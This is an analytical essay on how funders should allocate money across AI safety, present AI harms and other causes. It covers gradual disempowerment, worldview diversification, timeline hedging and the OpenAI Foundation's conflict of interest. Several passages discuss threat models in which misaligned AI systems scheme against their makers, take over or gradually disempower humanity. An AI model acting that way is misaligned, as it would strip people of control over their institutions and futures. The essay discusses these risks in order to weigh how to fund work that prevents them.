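
In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone. People would still own the companies and data centres, so income that once went to workers would go to human shareholders. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and agree to stop. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people, unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans being disempowered is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

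In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replies that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. One reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered it. In the same discussion, a defender of the paper pointed out that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Ownership protects people less than it seems to if it depends on a state that no longer needs them.

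*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues from sociology that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, as though societies would put up no meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, strike or vote for bans long before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, but they don't show that the companies would win. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would end well, since the conflict could itself be severe.

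Davidson's most important objection for a funder is that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond, whereas a sudden takeover may leave no second chance. This is a good reason to delay expensive programmes but a weaker one to delay measurement, because nobody in 2032 will be able to collect good data for 2026. Kulveit and colleagues want to track, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how well democratic procedures still influence governments. A small grant for such measures has a clearer path to lowering risk than a large one for ordinary job retraining, and some of the data would also show concentration of power, the threat Davidson emphasises.

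### Should preventing extinction come first?

David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, draws a much narrower conclusion about what to fund. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and runs Evitable, a nonprofit that helps society confront AI risks. When researchers asked him in January 2026 how societies could become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026) replied that the question assumed people would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not, either suddenly or through gradual disempowerment. He argues that preventing it should be "an overriding priority" because all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. His main remedy is an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

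Even a high risk of extinction would not make this work "meaningless". If there were a 60% chance of extinction in 2031, a school programme's benefits after that year would keep 40% of their expected value, and any benefits before then would count in full.

Krueger has a better argument based on the size of the stakes. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, about 8,000 of the people now alive. At SoGive's rough price of $1 billion per basis point, this would cost $10 million, or $1,250 a life. Few programmes for workers or children in rich countries could match that. But a funder who thought SoGive's price was a thousand times too low would reach the opposite conclusion.

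Krueger also says that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level. That is a reason to want a ban, but a funder can't use it to work out where the next dollar does the most good. A grant that cuts the risk from 50% to 49.9% is extremely valuable even though 49.9% is unacceptable. A ban would need governments that can negotiate and enforce it, and voters who support it, so some work on institutions could serve Krueger's own priority.

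People who put present harms first reject the forecast of catastrophe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging organisation Signal, who told a conference in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today", through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power. The paper adds that 60 years of AI research have produced no self-improving or strategically misaligned systems, which should make people more sceptical that a catastrophe is approaching.

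The 60 years are poor evidence of whether a far more capable AI would scheme against its makers. A chess program from 1995 couldn't have schemed, so its good behaviour hardly favours either view. The Hugging Face attack has also somewhat weakened the claim that nothing of the kind has happened.

A stronger reply holds even if the forecast is right. The people AI harms today are identifiable and have a claim to help now, and a funder can find out whether a grant helped them. A funder trying to prevent extinction may spend hundreds of millions of dollars and never learn whether it changed the odds. This is a serious reason for some funders, especially governments, to put present harms first. But it justifies helping people for their own sake, and gives no reason to think the help makes a catastrophe less likely.

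### Does one worry crowd out another?

The two camps also disagree about whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this position. If the editors were right, money spent warning about extinction would make present harms harder to address, and the two kinds of grant would conflict.

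*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe.

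In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly found, using other evidence, that attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk.

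These findings are about what people worry about, and they may not apply to funding, because a person can worry about two things at once but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas and funding or regulators' attention.

A funder who hopes that work on present harms will win support for preventing catastrophe needs evidence that concern about present harms leads to concern about future ones. Polls offer little such evidence. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* claims that nearly three-quarters of Americans want state and federal governments to ensure that the technology in families' lives is cutting-edge and safe. The figure comes from a children's advocacy group, and someone could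 want this without wanting any limit on the most powerful AI systems.

### When campaigners joined forces

Recent American legislation provides better evidence. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The advocacy group Encode AI (2025) announced that it was leading more than 140 organisations against the proposal with Common Sense Media and two other groups that work on behalf of young people. Days later, 99 senators voted to remove it. If the ban had passed, California and New York could not have enforced the catastrophic-risk laws they adopted afterwards. State attorneys general and lawmakers also opposed the ban, so nobody can say how much the children's groups contributed.

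California's law, SB 53, sets transparency and safety rules for the largest AI developers. A California Assembly analysis lists Encode among its sponsors and describes support from civil society, labour and AI safety groups, and from Anthropic. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill* reports that several consumer and digital rights groups wrote to the governor, arguing that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged. Despite this broad coalition, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

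Some of the parents who wrote to New York's governor in support of the RAISE Act had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media, according to Techyes' *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, which appears to repost a press report. The bill would stop developers from releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. These parents therefore backed a law aimed at much larger disasters than the ones they had suffered.

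The alliance can also break. Check My Ads published a letter to the Senate's majority leader opposing a federal bill that supporters present as a national version of the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. The letter acknowledges that the bill contains important proposals but objects that it would override state laws. AI companies could then claim that almost any state rule on civil rights, fraud or children's safety regulates AI "development", and states with small legal budgets might give up. Someone worried only about catastrophe might accept losing those state protections in exchange for the federal bill, but groups that had spent years winning them would not.

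Child advocacy groups also have their own priorities. In September 2025, while California was deciding on SB 53, Common Sense Media was campaigning for AB 1064, a separate bill on AI companions for children. Money given to such a group may fund a campaign unrelated to catastrophic risk.

People who care about present harms sometimes support laws on catastrophic risk, mainly when the law requires no sacrifice from them or when a common opponent threatens both causes. None of these cases shows that a grant for work on present harms created the support. Many of the groups already existed, and the parents had their own reasons. The evidence best supports modest grants that bring existing groups together around a particular bill.

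### A study of teenagers and chatbots

The OpenAI Foundation's programme on young people shows why the justification for a programme matters. Zaremba chose this area because it combines "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". The programme could, for example, pay a university to follow 5,000 teenagers for three years. Half of them, chosen at random, would get a chatbot that encourages them to turn to friends and family when they are lonely, and the rest would get the ordinary version.

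The study is easy to justify as a way to help young people. It could show whether a change in design reduces loneliness or improves schoolwork, and companies could make that change for millions of users. This justification assumes that the results arrive before the product is obsolete and that companies act on them. The funder could also say in advance what would change its mind, for instance that it would stop funding this kind of design if the two groups fared equally well.

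The risk-factor argument also requires that heavy chatbot use makes teenagers less able to think or cooperate, and that this weakens society's defences once they are adults. A 14-year-old in 2026 will be 19 when Krueger expects AI to have surpassed people, which is too young to run a ministry or supervise an AI laboratory. The study makes more sense if people lose influence over decades. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how common and deep people's relationships with AI become, and the study could supply some of that information if it also recorded which decisions teenagers hand over to a chatbot. As described, though, it mostly measures loneliness and grades, so this justification doesn't support it.

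Work on jobs, children and institutions might build expertise that helps against larger dangers. A team that learned to detect when a chatbot manipulates a lonely teenager could use similar methods to test whether an AI system manipulates the officials who rely on it. The funder would have to pay for that second use, because a study of teenagers doesn't ensure that anyone will attempt it.

Winning political support is a poor reason to fund this research. The parents in New York acted because of their children's deaths, but a careful study might find that chatbots do most teenagers no harm, or even some good. If the funder needs an alarming result, the research isn't independent. The OpenAI Foundation also has a reason to want a reassuring result, since an alarming one could lower the value of its stake in OpenAI. A funder that wants laws on catastrophic risk would do better to pay campaigners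 openly and leave the researchers free to report whatever they find.

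## Can disagreement over values and forecasts justify a spread?

A funder may be unsure whether today's children or future generations have the stronger claim on its money, and want to do something for each. It can then pay for both alignment research and a study of lonely teenagers without claiming that the study makes a catastrophe less likely. Under this policy, called worldview diversification, a funder divides its budget among several sets of moral and factual assumptions and spends each share according to one of them. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, adopted the policy. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morality and how far to trust rough calculations.

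One of his examples compares helping hens with helping people. He estimated that campaigns against cages could spare more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. Saving a year of human life through a malaria charity cost about $100. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter. Few views in between make the two equally good, so a funder that followed its best guess would give nearly all its money to one of them.

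Like Tomasik, Karnofsky thinks philanthropists don't need to diversify to make returns less variable, as investors do. His own case for spreading money applies only if the funder finds several worldviews highly plausible and putting everything behind one of them would bring strongly diminishing returns. For causes such as AI risk, he guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

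Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of its budget would do 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. If it puts the whole budget behind the best, ten times the money does only twice the good, or 10 units. If it spreads the money evenly, it gets 5 + 9 = 14. If returns keep falling at the rate Karnofsky guessed, the funder does the most good, 15.7 units, by giving the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others, or about 53% of the budget. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as each of the others, it should get about 99%. Karnofsky accepts that his argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude.

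He estimated that returns for a cause such as AI risk would start to diminish strongly only when funding exceeded tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2026 are far larger, so either the field can now use much more money than he expected, or returns have already fallen far.

### Reasons beyond diminishing returns

The calculation treats good done for hens and good done for people as amounts of the same thing. Karnofsky doubts that this always makes sense, so he adds an argument that doesn't depend on it. His example has ten people who each care about a different cause and don't yet know which of them will become very rich. They could agree that whoever gets the money will share it among all ten causes.

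With his guess about returns, this agreement would give each cause 1 unit of good for certain. Without it, each person would have a one-in-ten chance of controlling the whole fortune and doing 2 units of good for their own cause, an average of 0.2. All ten should therefore accept the agreement, and they can do so without deciding how many hens are worth one child. The one who becomes rich gives up half of the good they could have done for their favourite cause. This is a good argument for treating other people's values fairly. It applies less clearly to one funder's private doubts, because there is no other person to whom the funder owes a share.

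Karnofsky's other reasons are practical. A funder that has worked in a field for years can expand there quickly if it changes its mind about which causes matter most. It can advise donors who disagree with it, and use what it learns in one field to do better in another.

Funding several fields also makes it easier to judge the funder's record. If it backs one long shot with a 20% chance of success and fails, nobody can tell whether its judgement was bad. If it backs ten such long shots and they are independent, it has an 89% chance of at least one success, so ten failures would suggest bad judgement. Karnofsky cautions that a single organisation's bets share some reasoning, which makes ten of them less informative than they look.

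He recommends all this to large funders who are deeply unsure, not to someone who gives $100,000 a year or someone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Dividing the money into buckets

In 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants. The main buckets would focus on the long-term future, on people alive in the next few decades, and on the near term with substantial weight given to animals. It expected to recommend at least half the money for the long-term future and about 10% for straightforward charity, such as proven health programmes. It also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research, partly to keep experienced staff in both.

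One reason for the buckets was that averaging over moral views can give contradictory answers. Suppose you think a hen is equally likely to matter a hundredth or a millionth as much as a person. If you measure everything in human lives, a hen is worth about 0.005 of a person on average, so one person is worth about 200 hens. If you measure everything in hens, a person is worth either 100 hens or a million, which averages to about 500,000. The same beliefs give exchange rates that differ by a factor of 2,500, depending on the unit. A funder with a separate bucket for each view doesn't have to choose a unit.

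Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes the organization's current policy, which uses four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Coefficient Giving finds the moral argument the most compelling, because more evidence can't settle a dispute about whose suffering counts. It admits that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and that it has no precise formula for setting each worldview's share.

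The shares can change a lot within a year. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge.

### What fixed shares leave undone

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere objects to a simple version of this policy, in which a funder gives each cause a fixed amount every year. He shows that such a funder will value the causes inconsistently and miss changes that would help all of them.

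Suppose a foundation gives $100 million to hen campaigns and $100 million to malaria charities every year. In the first year, another $1 million for the hen campaigns would spare 10 million hens, while the last $1 million spent on malaria saves 200 lives. By not moving that $1 million from malaria to hens, the foundation treats one life as worth more than 50,000 hens. In the second year, the hen campaigns have fewer good opportunities and the malaria charities have more, so the last $1 million spent on hens spares only 4 million, while another $1 million for malaria would save 500 lives. If the foundation keeps the same budgets, it now treats one life as worth less than 8,000 hens.

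If the funder had moved $1 million from malaria to hens in the first year and $1 million from hens to malaria in the second, it would have spared 6 million more hens and saved 300 more lives at no extra cost. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better and nothing worse.

Sempere would prefer the foundation to decide how much it values results in one field relative to another, and then equalise marginal value across fields and years. He guesses that the research needed to do this would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. But he admits that estimates of value are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes much work on AI risk.

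Part of this loss comes from the fixed yearly budget. A foundation that funded only malaria charities would also do worse if it spent exactly $100 million every year than if it adjusted its spending to the opportunities available. It could fix that by letting staff save money when opportunities are weak and spend it when they are strong, which doesn't require comparing benefits to hens with benefits to people.

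A budget can represent several moral views fairly without maximising any single measure. A parliament with ten parties isn't defective just because its spending doesn't match one party's ranking. This justifies giving each view a share, but it doesn't justify refusing an exchange that every side would welcome. For example, if the people in charge of the hen budget and the malaria budget would both gain by swapping money between years, fairness is no reason to refuse.

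The natural fix is to let the managers of different buckets trade. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan described such possible deals. More money would go to the long-term future if the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation rose above an agreed level, and more would go to the near term if it fell below another. Sempere objects that the terms of any trade would depend on who bargains harder, which has nothing to do with how much good the money does. He suspects that most funders would prefer exchange rates they had thought about directly.

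Trading could also let mistaken alarm about AI empty another bucket, which separate buckets were supposed to prevent. Suppose the manager of the AI bucket becomes more alarmed every year, borrows from the animal bucket each time, and promises to repay the money when the danger recedes. If the alarm is mistaken but never fades, the animal bucket eventually runs out. The lender could ask the AI manager to name in advance some events that would make the danger look smaller, with a repayment due if they happen. The vague promise would then be close to what the fourth condition of the coherence test requires.

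How a funder defines the buckets also matters. If a bucket can only help animals, its manager has to keep spending on them after the good opportunities have run out, whereas a bucket that belongs to people who care about both animals and humans can move on to human causes. A bucket reserved for "AI" has the same weakness, but one reserved for preventing global catastrophes lets its manager leave AI altogether when the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

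### Shared values, different routes

None of this determines how a funder should divide money between preventing misuse and preventing loss of control. People who care most about animals, people alive today or future generations can all want a lower chance of an AI catastrophe, though they may disagree about how much of their money to spend on lowering it. But it is mostly a question of fact whether $10 million lowers that chance more when spent on alignment research or on DNA screening.

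Suppose two people split an AI safety budget in half. If both believe that alignment research reduces the risk most per dollar, both halves will go to alignment, even if the two have very different values. Coefficient Giving's scheme places AI and biosecurity under the same worldview, which concerns global catastrophic risk. Its moral uncertainty may therefore explain why it funds both hen welfare and alignment, but not why it funds respirators as well as alignment.

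Values matter when the disasters differ in severity. Suppose one grant lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people by 1 percentage point, and another lowers the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the first saves a million lives on average and the second saves 400,000. Someone who also counts all the generations who would never be born after an extinction would choose the second. A funder torn between these two views has a moral reason to support both grants, provided the grants really address disasters that differ this much in severity.

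Moral disagreement can also justify spending some of the money on present harms such as lost jobs, but that gives the funder a second goal, which should have its own budget.

Distrust of speculation is harder to classify. Two people with the same values can disagree about whether to act on a long chain of guesses about future AI. Karnofsky counts this as part of a worldview, because a calculation can't fairly settle whether to trust calculations. Such distrust could support giving a share of funding to work with measurable results, such as persuading more DNA companies to screen orders. But the two people still want the same outcome, so later evidence about which kinds of grants succeed should affect both their views.

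### Two forecasts and one budget

Factual disagreement calls for a different calculation. Suppose a funder can make one of two grants and takes two forecasts of AI progress seriously. Grant A would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1.0 percentage point if the first forecast is right and by 0.1 if the second is right. Grant B would cut it by 0.1 or 0.8. The funder gives the first forecast a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance. On average, grant A removes

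0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 points

and grant B removes

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 points.

The funder should therefore choose A, even though it is far from sure of the forecast that favours A. The table compares giving all the money to A with splitting it, assuming that half the money has half the effect.

| Use of the budget | First forecast right | Second forecast right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
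| All on A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| All on B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Half on each | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 56% on A, 44% on B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

An even split achieves almost as much under one forecast as under the other, but it removes 0.13 points less risk on average. The allocation in the last row minimises the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what the funder achieves and what it could have achieved had it known which forecast was right. That gap is 0.39 points under either forecast, compared with 0.70 for a funder who puts everything on A and turns out to be wrong. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, lists planning to minimise regret instead of maximising impact alongside treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In this example, minimising regret leaves 0.11 points more risk on average.

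Giving each forecast a fair share of the budget makes no sense here, because nobody is wronged when a funder declines to bet on a forecast it thinks less likely. People who care about hens, by contrast, can complain if a budget ignores what they value. The choice still depends on the 60% probability assigned to the first forecast, since B becomes the better grant if that probability falls below 44%. A funder whose staff disagree about whether it is above or below 44% has a good reason to pay for better forecasts before committing most of its money.

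### What makes a hedge worthwhile

Diminishing returns can reverse the result even if the funder's uncertainty stays the same. Suppose half the money buys 81% of each grant's effect, as Karnofsky's guess about returns implies. An even split then removes 0.81 × (0.64 + 0.38), or about 0.83 points on average, which beats giving everything to A. An even split does better whenever half the money achieves more than about 63% of the full effect.

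Learning can also justify a hedge, as in the earlier example of a test grant. If the funder knew which forecast was right before spending anything, it could always choose the better grant and remove 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 points on average. It could spend up to about 30% of its budget on finding out which forecast was right and still do better than by giving everything to A immediately.

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world probably won't end until the change is under way. If so, waiting for an answer would mean acting too late. But some forecasts can be ruled out as time passes. For example, a forecast that transformative AI will arrive within three years is false if three years pass without it.

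So it matters which work must start early. Suppose the first forecast is that AI arrives within three years, and the funder will have a second budget of the same size if it doesn't. If grant B could start from nothing at that point, the funder should spend everything on A now. That plan removes 1.0 point under the first forecast. Under the second, it removes 0.1 now and 0.8 later. The average across the two forecasts is 0.96.

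If B depends on specialists who need three years of training, starting late might remove only 0.1 points. Spending everything on A now would then remove an average of 0.68 points. If the funder instead spent 10% of today's budget on training the specialists, it would remove 0.9 points under the first forecast and 0.89 under the second, an average of about 0.90. A small early payment is worth far more here than its direct effect, but it is worthless if the funder has no money left to use the specialists when they are ready.

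### Short and long timelines

Funders face this choice whenever they decide how soon to expect very powerful AI. Ord's median date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has a median of 2030 for a somewhat different threshold, AI as good as top human experts at nearly every mental task. He still gives a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away.

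Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone warrants, because the world is least prepared for them. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on short timelines, though he says it is hard to know without seeing the whole portfolio. Some of the most useful work is slow, such as founding a research field, training students or building a movement. For example, he helped start Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined it.

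He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence, and gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. A five-year project would therefore have about an 80% chance of finishing in time, and would be worth choosing over a quick one if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good when it does. If the median forecast for transformative AI were 2030, the five-year project would be too late more than half the time, and would have to do more than twice as much good. People who agree on how much good a project would do if it finished in time can therefore disagree about funding it because their forecasts differ.

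Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) multiplies the probability of each AI timeline by how much good a person or a grant could do if it came true. It compares timelines in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If AI comes early, money for safety is scarcer and a takeover is more likely, so each effort may prevent more harm. But a longer wait gives the field time to grow and to understand the problem. The note concludes that researchers who can start at once should probably focus on the shorter end of a range from two to ten years. Funders have more influence towards the longer end, because in two years it would be hard to find people and projects able to use tens of billions of dollars well.

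Forethought calls this a rough research note, and some of its inputs are contestable. It estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes around 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. It values the 2045 case less than the 2035 case, largely because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Judgements like these depend on moral and political views, so people can disagree about them for more than the factual reasons the question first seemed to involve.

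Coefficient Giving has a separate team for projects that would be useful if transformative AI arrives before most decision-makers understand how fast it is progressing, according to *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, a job advertisement from late 2025. Its other AI teams focus on subjects such as policy or technical research, and Coefficient Giving describes them as hedging across different timelines. It also thinks that most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive.

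All three reasons for hedging apply to this arrangement. Each team can look for its best grants before returns fall too far. A team that asks only what would help in the next few years may find projects that a specialist in technical research, for example, would never see in an application. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving values money that reaches them today more than money that arrives in two years. Long-term work therefore can't simply wait until short timelines have proved wrong.

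The arrangement doesn't show how large the hedge should be, and the advertisement gives no budget for the new team. It lists, as a possible task for a new chief of staff, a memo on how much of the division's work "is betting on short timelines" and how to shift that share in either direction. The memo would be more useful if it included dates as well as amounts. For example, Coefficient Giving could decide that if, at the end of 2027, AI still can't do AI research without people, it will move a specified part of the short-timelines budget to training, new institutions and other slow work. It could also decide what to do if AI reaches that point sooner than expected, such as cutting projects that would need five years to produce results.

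## What do wide and narrow funding cost in practice?

A funder that hedges across alignment, biosecurity and labour policy needs staff who can tell good work from bad in each field. Someone who can judge a proof about how AI systems learn may not know whether a respirator design will work. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that limited staff time was the main constraint on its impact, even though it had already shortened its investigations and removed steps from its approval process.

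A funder in that position has to consider how much good it can do with the next hour of staff time as well as the next dollar. Suppose a $10 million grant in a familiar field would do 8 units of good and take 100 hours to investigate, while a $1 million grant in a new field would do 2 units and take 200 hours. The smaller grant does two and a half times as much good per dollar. But with 1,000 hours and $100 million available, the funder can make ten of the larger grants and do 80 units of good, or five of the smaller ones and do 10, so it should make the larger grants. Good small projects in unfamiliar fields then go unfunded unless a funder who already knows the field supports them.

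Hiring a specialist for each field solves this only if the field gets enough money. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, that adds 0.3% to the cost of a $100 million programme and 30% to the cost of a $1 million one.

Breadth also makes mistakes harder to catch. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. That speed is sensible when the investigator and the approver both know the subject, but when only one of them does, the second person's approval is a much weaker check.

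Spreading money thinly may leave grants below the minimum useful scale, and it can also hurt grantees in other ways. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, describes funders who keep an organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years as its only backer, without ever giving it enough to do its job well. Toma, who has worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, blames ego, inertia and personal relationships. She argues that large, multi-year grants let organisations attract talent and take risks in a way that small, restricted grants do not.

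### One large bet inside a broad portfolio

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation, shows that a funder can support many fields and still concentrate its money in one field on a single organisation. The grant is slightly larger than the $157 million that the funder's technical AI safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants. Spending $160 million at that average size would require about 204 grants. If each grant took 80 hours of staff time, a figure invented for illustration, the work would occupy one person for around nine years.

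A broad funder can cope with a shortage of staff by making large grants. Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and that most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that it has made date from 2026.

The funder's high conviction may turn out to be wrong. Resolution is new, so it has no record as an organisation, and a mistake about its research plans would waste as much money as mistakes about 200 ordinary grants. It may also hire researchers who would otherwise have worked for other grantees, so the field would gain less research than the size of the grant suggests. A funder can limit its losses by releasing money in stages as results come in. But reviewing those results takes staff time, and good researchers may not leave secure jobs for an organisation with only a year's funding.

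### Who answers for the results?

Failure is easier to recognise in a narrow programme. The MacArthur Foundation listed 18 programmes on its website when Julia Stasch became president in 2014, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets*. By the time she left in 2019, it was closing 13 areas of work to make room for four "Big Bets", large programmes with an end date. One aimed to stop the production of material for nuclear bombs. An outside assessment published in 2021 found no clear path from the grants to that goal in the time allowed, and MacArthur ended the programme.

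A foundation that supports ten loosely related fields can nearly always point to one that is doing well. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2035, each of its teams can claim some credit, and nobody will be able to show which deserves it. MacArthur met the fourth condition of the coherence test, since it had a finding that led it to move money, but its grantees thought it had drawn the wrong conclusion. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people had worked on the problem since the 1960s and that expecting a breakthrough within five or ten years could be unrealistic. A funder that wants to be held to a result therefore has to choose one its grantees could plausibly reach in time.

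Responsibility also becomes less clear when ordinary causes are labelled as AI work. As AI budgets grow, applicants have a reason to describe their existing work in terms of AI, and funders can present a general programme as part of a response to AI. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million through its People-First AI Fund to groups working on subjects such as civic engagement and job training, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. That was about 99% of the Foundation's giving for the year. The Foundation presents the fund as help for communities and doesn't claim that it prevents catastrophes, but anyone who classified its grants by title would greatly overestimate its spending on AI safety.

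Funders can check for relabelling by asking applicants what they would do differently if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A theatre or a food bank would probably carry on as before, so the AI label adds nothing to the case for funding it. A team that tests new models for dangerous abilities would soon run out of work. Many projects, such as wastewater monitoring, fall between these extremes.

### A foundation that owns part of an AI company

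The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI is a more serious problem than labels. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on the company's board.

Suppose a law slowing the development of the most powerful models lowered OpenAI's value by 10%. The Foundation's holding, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, would lose $16.7 billion, more than 16 times the $1 billion it planned to give in its first year of large grants. A grant for respirators, by contrast, costs the Foundation only the price of the respirators. Even board members who cared only about doing good could persuade themselves to protect the shares, because the shares pay for future grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has defended the structure on much the same grounds, saying the company's success increases what the nonprofit can spend on philanthropy.

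The Foundation therefore has a motive to fund resilience rather than work that would constrain OpenAI. Its biosecurity and cybersecurity grants help society cope with AI and leave the company free to build it. But a funder with no shares in OpenAI could make the same choice, and Coefficient Giving also pays for protective equipment. We can't tell from the choice of fields alone whether the conflict of interest influenced it. The critics in the Chronicle's article mostly object to how the Foundation is governed. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

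In its defence, the OpenAI Foundation can point to the parts of its programme that might constrain OpenAI, such as its support for independent evaluators and its plan to fund stronger industry standards. In September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was joining its board. OpenAI makes a related argument for its contribution to the UK's Alignment Project. It says nobody can predict exactly how AI will develop, so progress needs independent researchers who try different approaches.

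A grant to one of its critics may be the most useful evidence in the Foundation's favour. PICO California, a network of community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000. Its director told the Chronicle that the grant restricted its advocacy no more than the law already does, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. But OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including coalition members, to look for ties to Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Some of those nonprofits saw this as intimidation. Neither episode shows how the Foundation would treat an applicant whose work might delay the release of an OpenAI model.

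The Foundation could remove some of the doubt by giving a fixed sum to an independent grant-maker to spend as it liked, including on campaigns for binding laws. Selling shares would help too. If the Foundation sold half its stake and put the money into unrelated investments, the same 10% fall would cost it about $8.4 billion instead of $16.7 billion. Eyes on OpenAI already wants it to diversify, though mainly to protect the money in case AI shares collapse. As OpenAI's parent, the Foundation can also constrain the company without making any grants, and paying an outside evaluator achieves little if the board ignores the findings.

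Other funders may face a milder version of this conflict. Coefficient Giving is preparing for many new donations, though it calls the amount and timing unclear. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates them at $40 billion a year and says they depend on two companies' stock-market listings. Donors who become rich from these listings could lose money if they supported strict limits on AI, at least until they had sold their shares.

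### Slow giving is a separate complaint

Critics also fault the OpenAI Foundation for how little it gives. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Five per cent of its $167 billion in assets would be $8.4 billion a year. The $1 billion it announced in March 2026 was about 0.6% of those assets.

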